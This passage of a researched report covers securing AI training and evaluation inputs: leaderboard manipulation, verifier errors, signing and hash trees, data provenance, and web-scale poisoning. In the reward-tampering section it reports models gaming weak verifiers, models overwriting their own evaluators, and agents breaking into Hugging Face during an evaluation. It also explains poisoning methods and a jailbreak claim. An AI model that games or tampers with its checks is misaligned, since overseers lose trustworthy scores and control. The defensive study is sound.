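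In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues tested attacks on about 100,000 real votes covering 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 strategic votes raised some models by as many as 20 places. Two other methods each gained up to 15 places without dishonest votes. An attacker can submit extra models that lose to the target but beat its rivals, which lowers the rivals' scores. The attacker can also ask questions of a kind the target answers unusually well, such as questions in Hungarian, and vote truthfully. Combining these two methods raised one model by 45 places.

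In early 2025 the arena already used bot detection and limited how fast a visitor could vote, and it was adding logins and a test to tell people from bots. It knew of no real attempts at manipulation at the time. These measures do little against truthful votes on slanted questions, for which Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping the questions by topic or language and weighting the groups equally. To defend against added models, they tested giving less weight to wins by weak models. This reduced the largest possible gain from 15 places to 8, although the average possible gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. Large leaderboards are harder to manipulate because the number of manipulations needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes. LMArena's main text ranking has over 5 million votes.

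Someone who can edit the stored votes can change a ranking with far fewer of them. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, changed which model ranked first in a set of 57,477 votes by reversing three of them. The top two models were almost tied, so the result is stronger evidence that the top rank meant little than that an attack would be easy. A buyer can require that the models' confidence intervals, the ranges of scores consistent with the votes, do not overlap. Across seven datasets, reversing a ranking under that rule took about 13 times as many changes on average. The buyer would still do better to run its own private test.

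### Why honest errors and tampering look alike

Verifiers make plenty of mistakes without any help from attackers. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of these mistakes. Let f be the share of wrong answers that pass (false passes) and m the share of right answers that fail (false failures). If the errors are random, a wrong answer earns f on average and a right one earns 1 − m. The difference is

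J = 1 − f − m.

Training relies on telling better answers from worse ones, so the model learns faster when J is higher. With f = 10% and m = 20%, J is 0.7, and the model learns at roughly 70% of the normal rate. If J is zero, the model learns nothing useful, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. In one experiment, researchers reversed the marks on 40% of questions, which lowers J to 0.2. The model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% after training on correct marks. Other models are less robust, and one collapsed when only 30% of marks were reversed.

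Errors that a model can learn to cause are much more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the verifier passed any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to include the word, and its real accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training. Few answers may contain such a word before training, so a verifier with a low measured error rate can still ruin the model's accuracy.

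Egashira and colleagues planted that error on purpose, but ordinary judges have similar faults. One judge tended to approve answers that began with a stock phrase about reasoning, and during training 94% of the model's outputs turned into that phrase. The owner of either system would have seen scores rise while real ability fell.

The faulty rule alone may not show whether the fault was deliberate. One audit found a mathematics checker that accepted answers wrong by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. This was an ordinary software fault, but an auditor who found the same fault in the bank's fee checker could reasonably suspect fraud.

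Knowing which errors a verifier normally makes can help a little in detecting tampering. When programs that compare answers with a key make errors, they mostly reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. In one test, such a program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model marking the same test accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. A sudden rise in wrong answers accepted by an answer-matching program is therefore worth investigating, starting with the record of who changed the program.

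### Auditing a verifier before use

To audit a verifier, the bank has people mark a sample of the assistant's answers without seeing the verifier's marks, then compares the two sets of marks. It should keep the sample secret, since an attacker who knew which answers were in it could make the verifier behave correctly on those alone. Other language models are a poor substitute for human markers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, made such similar errors that their combined votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

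Suppose the bank compares marks on 10,000 answers about fees, 100 of which are about charges for repaying a mortgage early. The verifier passes all 100.

| Kind of question | Answers | Wrong answers | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early repayment | 100 | 60 | 60 (100%) | 0 |
| All other fees | 9,900 | 1,900 | 16 (0.8%) | 24 (0.3%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,960 | 76 (3.9%) | 24 (0.3%) |

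The verifier disagrees with the people on 100 answers, so overall agreement is 99%. It scores the assistant at 80.9% when the true figure is 80.4%, a difference too small to raise suspicion. Yet it marks all of the assistant's answers on early repayment as correct, when only 40% are.

This fault would do limited harm in training. All eight answers to a question about early repayment would pass, so every advantage would be zero and the assistant would not improve on those questions. But if the verifier identifies the class from the answer instead of the question, the assistant could learn to mention early repayment in every answer and get full marks regardless of quality.

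Marking all 10,000 answers by hand would be expensive. A random sample of 300 would include about two of the 60 wrong answers on early repayment, with a 16% chance of including none. The bank should therefore sample each class separately, and sample rare but costly classes more heavily. If people find n wrong answers in a class and the verifier has failed them all, the bank can be 95% confident that the class's true rate of false passes is below about 3/n. With 60 wrong answers, the limit is 5%.

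This helps only with classes that somebody thought to separate, and an attacker may choose another, such as answers that mention a particular company. The auditors should also look for anything the disagreements have in common, read the marking code, and submit blank and irrelevant answers to see whether any pass.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested how well an audit predicts what training will do. They used access rules, which decide whether to allow or block an action, and covered all 124,416 possible situations, so a program could work out exactly which facts justified each decision. The model had to explain decisions by citing those facts and was scored from 0 to 1 for accuracy.

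In one experiment, researchers built faulty verifiers and measured how often each preferred the worse of two explanations. A verifier that checked only the final decision did so 50.4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Another checked whether the cited facts were enough to justify the decision, but not whether any were irrelevant. It preferred the worse explanation 20.8% of the time and was *optimistic*, meaning that on average it scored explanations above their true value.

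Training on the optimistic verifier led the model to pad its explanations. In one case it cited eight facts when three were enough. The verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. A model trained on exact marks improved to 0.87 on average. Training on the verifier that checked only decisions soon stalled because nearly every answer passed, and the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps. The audit, together with a short trial run, predicted the kind of failure but did not reliably predict its severity. The main experiments used one training method and models of about 4 billion parameters.

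One of the faulty verifiers closely resembles a captured standard. It used a copy of the access rules with one rule missing and made the wrong decision in 10.1% of situations. Yet it preferred the worse explanation only 4.2% of the time, so an audit of explanations alone would have rated it among the best. To find the missing rule, the auditor needs a trusted copy of the approved rules.

An audit before training can also go out of date. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a verifier without an answer key correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model, but only 17% from a strong one. The test did not involve training, but it suggests that a verifier may become less reliable as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false passes and false failures on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the one used for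 training.

### When the system alters its own marking

A model in training is also a possible attacker, because it gains from any change that raises its score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *reward tampering* for an agent's interference with the process that produces its reward. The agent may change the reward function or the information it receives. For example, a coding agent could edit the tests that score its program, or give the tests a false record of what the program did. Padding an explanation to get a higher score is different because it exploits a weak verifier without changing it.

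Gupta and Joshi review experiments in which models could overwrite their own evaluator. In one, a small model called Phi-4-mini eventually cheated in 99.9% of attempts, while its real success rate on programming problems was 1.2%. Models in these experiments often tried to tamper early on, failed, went back to ordinary work and later tampered successfully. This happened most readily when they rarely succeeded honestly. A period without tampering early in training is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped trying.

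Models can also learn to cheat from training examples. In another experiment, six models first trained on worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without those examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their real performance stopped improving but did not collapse.

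In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Discouraging tampering during training helps only partly. Researchers found a pattern in Phi-4-mini's internal activity that accompanied cheating, then reduced the reward for attempts that showed it. Cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and real success rose to 12%. Restricting access may work better. In a separate test of tool-using agents, making the grading system harder to exploit reduced cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate.

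The bank should run its marking code and keep the answer key on a separate machine that the assistant cannot write to, and return only the marks. Signing the tests would reveal an edit only if the assistant also cannot change the program that checks the signature.

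## Locking the approved version with hashes, signatures and change control

Moving the answer key to a separate machine protects it from the assistant, but not from the engineers who run that machine. To guard against its own staff too, the bank needs a procedure in which no one person can both change a standard and get the change accepted. For the file of preference labels, it would work like this:

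1. The data team freezes the version it wants to use and gives it a number.
2. A program computes the frozen file's hash.
3. Two people, neither of whom can edit the file alone, compare it with the previous version and sign the hash.
4. The bank enters the signatures in a log that accepts new entries but reveals any change to old ones.
5. Each time the training software loads the file, it recomputes the hash, checks the signatures and the log entry, and stops if anything fails.

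The earlier steps achieve little without the last one. xAI had a review process in May 2025, but somebody bypassed it and the company's servers ran the unreviewed prompt.

The bank should also store the frozen file as its trusted copy, so that it can restore the original if the hash reveals a change. The storage should prevent files from being overwritten, and should be run by people who don't administer the working files. The hash is easier to protect because it is short enough to print and lock in a safe.

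### Following one changed label up a hash tree

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Flipping one label changes about half of those bits. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) write that a secure hash function must make it hard to find two inputs with the same output, and hard to find an input that produces a given output. An attacker would need around 2²⁵⁶ attempts to replace an approved file with a poisoned one that has the same hash. An insider who creates a harmless file and a poisoned one with matching hashes, then submits the harmless one for approval, would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts, still far more than any computer could make.

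A single hash of the whole file shows that something has changed, but not where. A *hash tree*, or Merkle tree, can also locate the change. A program hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. A million records give 500,000 hashes in the first round of pairing, 250,000 in the second, and a single root after the twentieth, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The bank's staff sign only the root.

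Suppose an attacker flips the label in record 700,001. This changes the record's hash, the 350,001st hash on the next level, the 175,001st on the level above, and so on up to the root. Only 21 of the tree's roughly two million hashes change, but the root is one of them, so the signatures no longer match. If the bank has kept the approved tree, it can compare the two trees from the root down, following whichever half differs, and reach the altered record in 20 steps.

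The tree also lets the bank prove that one record belongs to the approved set without revealing the others. The bank gives an auditor the record and the neighbouring hash at each of the 20 levels; the hashes total 640 bytes. The auditor hashes the record, combines the result with the first neighbour, hashes again, and continues up the tree. If the final result equals the signed root, the record was in the set.

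A record's hash protects only the data included in it. Gan and Ghodsi built a system that checks models and datasets as they load onto graphics processors (GPUs). They describe hashing an image's raw pixels and storing the label beside them, so the hash would apparently stay the same if somebody flipped the label. The bank should hash each record's question, both answers, label and annotator's name together.

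### Signatures and logs

A signer has a secret private key and a public key that anyone may have. The signing program computes a signature from the hash and the private key. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed that exact hash.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, lets publishers sign files without having to protect a private key for years. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), a publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate, and signs the file. Sigstore then records the signature in Rekor, its *transparency log*. Sigstore's *Rekor* describes the log as a tamper-resistant ledger that anyone can query for proof that it contains an entry.

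The log is also a hash tree. Its operator appends new entries and publishes a new root, and a short proof shows that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. If the operator altered or deleted an old entry, the new tree would no longer fit the roots that outsiders had saved. A dishonest operator could still show the bank one history and its auditor another. transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* explains that independent *witnesses* guard against this by checking that everyone sees a consistent log. *Rekor v2 GA*, Sigstore's announcement of the current version of its log, said witnessing would come soon, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* now lists it as part of the design. This version takes a few seconds to confirm an entry because it processes entries in batches.

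### What the current tools cover

A model usually consists of many files, and signing each one separately would let somebody combine approved files from different versions. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signature covers a list of all the files' hashes. The format comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, and works with a company's own keys or with Sigstore.

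Hashes and signatures protect stored files, while *attestation* can show what software is running. The processor isolates a virtual machine from the rest of the computer, measures the software that loads into it and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote party compares the measurement with the approved value before trusting the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation that covers an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs together, with the GPU releasing its session keys only after this check succeeds.

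That measurement covers software present at launch, so it would miss a prompt that the software fetches later. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation to the data, models and settings used in an operation, and to its outputs. The system can attest training, evaluation and chat sessions, and it slowed common operations by less than 11%.

| Tool | Weights, including reward models | Datasets and labels | Prompts, policies and thresholds |
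|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF specification | Yes | Yes, by name | Names configuration files but not prompts; can list any file |
| Sigstore's log | Records who signed | Records who signed | Records who signed |
| Attestation at launch | Only if part of the measured software | Only if part of the measured software | Only if part of the measured software |
| PAL*M | Yes | Yes, as the software reads them | Yes, when they are inputs to an attested operation |

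The tools don't need special features for a reward model, because it is stored like any other model. Support for datasets is recent. In April 2025, Google (2025) still called it a future goal, and the specification named datasets two months later. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes another format for signing both datasets and models.

Companies often sign fewer files than the tools allow. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and treat templates and settings as text that anyone may adjust later. The attack it describes exploits those unsigned files. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent the attack, but people who publish models openly rarely do this.

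### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's data-science site Kaggle tested a system that signs models automatically when people upload them and controls who may sign for an organisation. Both systems sign models late, but *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing as early as possible because an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication.

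Signing is more established for ordinary software than for AI models. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) names several major software projects and package collections that use Sigstore, though users still report difficulties with it. Sigstore's model-signing tool is newer, and *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labelled it "Alpha" in October 2025, six months after Google had announced a stable version 1.0. There is little public evidence that companies sign their prompts, labels or reward models internally, but outsiders couldn't easily tell if they did.

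People who run models on their own computers often download a *quantized* version, which somebody else has made smaller by storing the weights with less precision. The original developer's signature doesn't cover this new file. Whoever converted the file can sign it, but they could add a backdoor first and the signature would still be valid. To check the conversion, somebody has to repeat it and compare hashes.

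In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of quantized models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it exactly, partly because the file format has no field for the computing environment. In a trial on four collections, they could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information alone. After adding a compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. One compiler setting made the results identical across all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Until publishers adopt that setting, the bank can convert the signed original itself and have its own staff sign the result.

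### One signer or several

Suppose each authorised signer has a 2% chance of being bribed, tricked or hacked in a given year, and a 10% chance of being unavailable on a given day. If these events are independent, the bank's choice of rule has the following effects.

| Signatures required | Attacker can approve a change that year | Bank cannot approve a change that day |
|---|---|---|
| One particular person | 2% | 10% |
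| Any one of three people | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| Both of two people | 0.04% | 19% |
| Any two of three people | 0.12% | 2.8% |

Requiring signatures from any two of three people is safer than relying on one person and causes fewer delays, but a second person must read every change carefully. Each extra signature takes a computer little time to check, since all the signatures cover the same hash. The highest level of SLSA, a framework for securing how software is built, also requires review by two parties, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*.

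The calculation is too optimistic if the signers share a manager who can pressure them, if one administrator controls all their computers, or if the second signer approves whatever the first has signed. The author of a change should not count as one of its signers. The list of authorised signers needs the same protection as the labels, because an attacker who can add two names to it can approve any change.

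### Checks at release or at every load

Checking a file once, at release, takes little effort and catches damage done on the way from the supplier, but it misses anything that happens afterwards. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged ByteDance's internal models, and argue that insider attacks make it necessary to check files regularly, ideally before every use.

How long a check takes depends on the file. Hashing a prompt takes a fraction of a second, so the bank could check it before every message. Gan and Ghodsi found that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Their GPU version was up to 269 times faster. However, Sigstore reports verifying a much larger 14-gigabyte model in 1.8 seconds. The difference probably comes from the hash function, the hardware and the amount of parallel processing. At Sigstore's rate, even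 a 1.4-terabyte model would take only about three minutes. That delay matters little for a server that runs for weeks, but it matters more for a service that starts new servers whenever traffic rises.

### A private or public log

A public log is hard for the bank's administrators to rewrite, because outsiders keep copies of its roots. But it also reveals who signs the bank's files and how often. A hash can even reveal a file's contents if there are few possibilities. Suppose a file contains only the fraud threshold, to two decimal places between 0 and 1. A criminal could hash all 101 possible files and find the one that matches the log. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing it prevents this.

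Sigstore's software also lets a company run a private log. This keeps the bank's activity confidential, but the bank has to maintain the log, and an administrator who controls it could replace the whole history. The bank can limit this risk by sending the root to an outside auditor every day. The auditor could then detect a rewritten entry without seeing any of the files.

### How the procedure fails

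If the signers approve a poisoned file, it passes every check. CoSAI notes that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training and the data. Judging whether the data deserved approval requires checking where they came from. Once somebody finds the poison, the signatures help show who approved the file and which later models used it.

A thief with a stolen key can produce valid signatures for any file, and without a log the bank might never know. If the bank's software rejects files that are missing from the log, the thief has to leave an entry there, and the bank can notice a signature that none of its staff made. Red Hat also credits Sigstore's log with alerting developers to compromised keys. However, Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) warns that a log loses much of its value when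 nobody monitors new entries. Sigstore's short-lived certificates make an old key useless, but someone who takes over a signer's account can get a new certificate. Keeping the key on a separate hardware device, which the signing tool also supports, makes the key harder to copy.

Files can also change between the check and their use. An attacker who controls the storage could supply the approved labels when the software computes the hash, then altered ones when training begins. The logs would still show a successful check. If the file is small, the software can avoid this by loading it once into protected memory, then checking and using only that copy.

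Large datasets don't fit in memory, and training software reads their records in random order. Gan and Ghodsi, like Chantasantitam and colleagues, therefore hash each record as the software reads it and combine the hashes so that order doesn't affect the result. After a full pass through the data, the result must match the signed value. This adds little overhead, but by then the model may have trained on altered records, and the bank would have to discard it. Checking each record against the signed root before using it would stop the attack at once, but would require about 20 extra hashes per record.

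Old versions are a subtler problem because their signatures remain valid. An attacker could restore last year's fraud policy, with a loophole that the bank has since closed, and it would pass the hash and signature checks. The July 2025 update at xAI that brought back old instructions had a similar effect by accident. To catch this, the software has to remember the highest version number it has accepted and refuse anything lower, and the attacker must not be able to reset that number. Red Hat says a public log can guard against certain attacks of this kind. The bank can also compare the version in use with the newest approved entry in its log. To restore yesterday's prompt in an emergency, staff have to have it signed again under a new number, so the bank needs signers on call.

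Finally, an attacker could alter the checking program so that it accepts their file while its reports look normal. The bank can test the checker with a deliberately damaged file, but a careful attacker would make it reject every bad file except their own. A better test is to run a second, separately obtained checker on another machine, because the two would give different results for the attacker's file. NVIDIA advises users to compare the hash of its recommended checking tool with an expected value. However, it also tells them to download the certificate for checking signatures from NGC, the same service that supplies the models. Anyone who controlled that service could replace the model, its signature and the certificate together, so the bank should get the certificate by another route and keep its own copy.

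### Thompson's compiler

Verifying the checking program requires another program, which somebody could also have altered. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how far this problem extends in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He used the example of a compiler, a program that translates human-written source code into instructions a computer can run.

Thompson first described a compiler with an added rule. Whenever it translated the program that checks passwords, it inserted a secret password that always worked. Anyone who read the compiler's source code could find this rule, so he added a second one. Whenever the compiler translated its own source code, it inserted both rules into the new compiler. The attacker could then delete both rules from the source. The source would look clean, but the altered compiler would still insert both rules into any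 new compiler it built from that source, and the new compiler would do the same.

The bank could therefore read every line of its checker's source, rebuild the checker, and still have one that accepts the attacker's file. Inspecting the compiler's source wouldn't help, and the tools for inspecting the finished program are programs that could be compromised too. Each extra check relies on another tool, so the bank eventually has to trust something for a reason other than another check of the same kind.

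The programmer David A. Wheeler proposed checking a suspect compiler with an independent one. The independent compiler builds the suspect compiler's source code, and the resulting program then builds the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and the process is exactly repeatable, the final program should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways to pass this test. The test depends on the kind of exact repeatability that Liu and Tsai found missing from quantized models.

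Attestation ultimately depends on trusting the processor and its manufacturer, and recent attacks show that this trust can be misplaced too. *$\pi$Creds* (2026) notes that attackers with physical access have extracted the keys that sign attestations, which makes those attestations worthless. It also notes that chip makers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one such attack, TEE.fail, on the Intel technology that PAL*M relies on. It also reports extracting a root secret from an older generation of AMD server processors, EPYC Milan, using software alone.

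Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes against insider threats. For its most important standards, the bank could also run the final check on two machines that have separate administrators and processors from different manufacturers. A person would then compare both results with the printed hash in the safe.

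## Establishing where reference data came from

The signatures on the bank's label file show that two people approved it and that nobody has changed it since. If an annotator took a bribe to mislabel messages a month before the signing, the signatures protect the false labels as well as the correct ones. Before signing, the two people need to know the file's *provenance*, meaning where the data came from, who made them, and what people or programs did to them afterwards.

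### What a provenance record contains

A useful record has an entry for every time a person or program created or changed the data. Each entry gives the time, the person or program responsible, the version of any tool used, and the data's hash before and after. The other details depend on the kind of data.

| Kind of data | Source | Maker | Later changes to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped document | Full web address and time of download | The site's owner at that time; the program that fetched the page | Text extraction, filtering, removal of duplicates |
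| Human label | The exact text the annotator saw and the version of the instructions | The annotator's account and employer | Corrections, merging with other people's labels |
| Machine-generated label | The exact input and prompt | The model, its version and settings; whoever ran it | Filtering by score, corrections after human checks |
| Purchased dataset | The supplier and the supplier's own records | The supplier's annotators and tools | Format conversion, sampling, relabelling by the buyer |

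Suppose a customer tells the bank that she paid a builder's invoice and later learned the account belonged to a scammer. The bank's record for her message might look like this, with hashes shortened to four characters.

| Event | Hash before | Hash after |
|---|---|---|
| Export program copies message 48,213 from the customer system | none | a41f |
| Redaction program, version 2.1, removes her name and account number | a41f | 7c09 |
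| Annotator 17 labels it "fraud report", using version 4 of the definition | 7c09 | e2b8 |
| Merging program adds it to the training set | 93d5 | 0f6a |

Each event should start from the hash where the previous one ended, but the merging program started from 93d5 instead of e2b8. An engineer might explain that he converted the annotators' spreadsheet to another format, which changes every hash. That may be true, but somebody who converted the file and also changed the label to "routine question" would leave the same gap. If the bank kept the annotator's file and the conversion program, an auditor can repeat the conversion and check whether the result has the hash 93d5. If it kept neither, the auditor can't tell what the annotator wrote. If every batch has a gap at this point, nobody is likely to ask about this one.

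*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a pipeline that would prevent the gap, because each stage signs its output before the next stage uses it.

Even an unbroken record is reliable only if its first entries are true. The third entry shows that someone using annotator 17's account chose "fraud report", but she may not have read the message, or someone else may have used her account. The record also can't reveal messages that never entered it. An attacker who removes 200 fraud reports before the export causes no hash mismatches, so the bank should also compare the number of exported messages with the number in the customer system.

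### Web addresses and timed snapshots

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the pictures would be expensive and might breach copyright or privacy. Developers download the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years after the maintainers made the list. The addresses and captions on the list stay the same, but whoever owns an address can change the picture there.

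Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call the resulting attack *split-view poisoning*, because the maintainers and later users see different content. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything, because domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and anyone can then buy them. In each of ten popular datasets, domains costing less than $60 a year in total would have given an attacker control of at least 0.01% of the images, which is about 40,000 images for LAION-400M. A newly published list can be vulnerable too. The COYO-700M dataset took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it.

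To test what such a purchase could achieve, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose images whose existing captions suited the attack and whose domains would have cost $1,000 in total. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker wanted in 60% of trials. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as obscene more than 90% of the time.

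They also bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, but found no sign that anyone had done so. In one dataset, only one domain had changed both its owner and its images, and it belonged to a domain trader who was showing advertisements.

The remedy is to publish a hash of each picture alongside its web address, so that the downloading program can discard any picture that has changed. Six of the datasets have since added hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added an option to check them to the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. Three datasets published after their paper first appeared still had no hashes. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

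Hash checks also reject many harmless images. A dataset from 2018 had 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the mismatched images had probably changed for ordinary reasons, such as a website resizing them. A *perceptual hash*, which stays the same after small changes to an image, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it. No hash helps if the attacker owned the domain before the maintainers first visited it.

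Wikipedia has a different weakness, which is that developers train on snapshots of the whole site. Volunteers usually undo malicious edits quickly, but an edit that is live when the snapshot copies the article stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call an edit timed for this purpose *frontrunning*. The English snapshot started on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so they could usually predict when it would reach an article to within about 30 minutes. About a third of reversals took more than an hour. From these figures, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried to poison so many articles at once.

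Wikipedia could copy articles into its snapshots in random order, which would make it harder to time a malicious edit. If volunteers take 2.5 hours to undo an edit and the snapshot takes 24 hours, a randomly timed edit has about a 10% chance of being live when its article is copied. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before publishing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would catch 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem, but US government guidance from 2025 still described the snapshots as taken at known times.

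### The DeepSeek R1 claim

As an example of a successful real attack, Banerjee and Aarne say that DeepSeek R1 learned from text that Pliny the Liberator had placed in public code repositories. Their only source for this is a February 2025 blog post, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), so the claim is only as strong as the evidence in that post.

According to the post, participants in an online discussion in July 2024 predicted that planted text would take about six months to affect new models. The following January, a prompt that mentioned Pliny and his work on removing models' restrictions got R1 to ignore its restrictions, reportedly while R1 had no internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 must have been trained on Pliny's repository, which held similar prompts for more than 25 models.

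The post is reasonable evidence that the prompt worked. It includes no control test, nothing from DeepSeek's training data, and no record of when, or whether, DeepSeek collected the repository. R1 might have complied with any request worded this way, whoever it mentioned, or it might have learned about Pliny from the many other people who discussed him online. Repeating the prompt with an invented name would help distinguish these explanations. If R1 could recite phrases found only in the repository, that would show it had trained on the text, but not that the text had weakened its restrictions. To show that, DeepSeek would have to retrain the model without the repository and compare the two versions.

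In a similar case, Pliny got the Chinese model Qwen to produce obscene song lyrics, and some observers called it data poisoning. Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks gave a different explanation in The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*. He said the model's search tool had found Pliny's repository while the model was answering. That would be prompt injection, with the training data unchanged. Search cannot explain R1's behaviour if R1 was offline, but the post's only evidence for that is the writers' own statement.

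R1 may plausibly have trained on Pliny's repository, since developers collect a lot of public code, but nobody has shown that it did or that this caused the failure. A record of the addresses DeepSeek downloaded from, with dates and hashes, would quickly settle whether R1 trained on the repository.

### Government guidance and record formats

On 22 May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published joint guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) addresses it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. The guidance itself, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), is advice with no legal force. Some of its ten practices, such as encryption and secure deletion, mainly protect secrecy. Others would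 help the bank to trace its labels:

- Keep provenance in a signed database that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.
- Sign the original data, and have whoever makes a revision sign the new version.
- Check the database's certificate before each training run, and if the check fails, stop and audit the whole database.
- Ask suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data.

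The supplier's certificate covers only *known* compromises, so a supplier that has never checked for poisoned data can sign it honestly. For pages collected from the open web, which have no approved original, the NSA suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many sites. It advises organisations that can't check such data to avoid using it for now.

The gradual attacks studied by Kloft and Laskov and by Kravchik and colleagues would look like natural drift. NSA's suggestion that slow changes in a system's accuracy are more likely to come from drift, and sudden ones from an attack, could therefore mislead a defender, though it may hold for careless attackers. The signed database would be more useful than the speed of the change because it would show where the new data came from.

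The guidance doesn't prescribe a file format for these records, and several exist. Each covers part of what the bank needs.

| Format | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV, OpenLineage | Which data came from which, and through what process | Whether the description is true, unless somebody signs and checks it |
| in-toto, SLSA | Signed statements about each production step, or about how somebody built a piece of software | Whether the material going into the first step was honest |
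| SPDX, CycloneDX | An inventory of a product's parts, including models and datasets | Who made a particular change and whether anyone reviewed it |
| C2PA content credentials | Signed details of a file's origin and edits | Whether the content is true |
| LakeFS and similar tools | Versions of stored data inside one organisation | Proof for outsiders who can't access the storage |

If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, the bank can use an inventory to look up every model that lists it. But the inventory would not help the bank trace the altered label. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that SPDX and CycloneDX don't record which working session introduced a change, or which model and tools produced it. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) describes PROV and OpenLineage as formats for data lineage, which is closer to what the bank needs. The bank could also sign each step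 with in-toto. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating any of these records as automatic proof that a system is safe or that a person with the right authority approved it.

When provenance is recorded matters as much as the format used. People often add provenance details after a dataset is finished, when they have to rely on memory or whatever files remain. *Atlas* (2025) instead builds the recording into the machine-learning system, close to where each change happens. It also lets outside users check a dataset's history without direct access to the data.

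### Proving which data trained a model

A supplier that sells the bank a model could hand over a complete, signed record of training data and still have trained the model on something else. A *proof of training data* is a procedure a developer uses to convince a verifier that particular data produced particular weights. The simplest proof is to repeat the whole training run, but this takes as much computation as the original and never gives exactly the same weights, because hardware varies slightly in how it does arithmetic.

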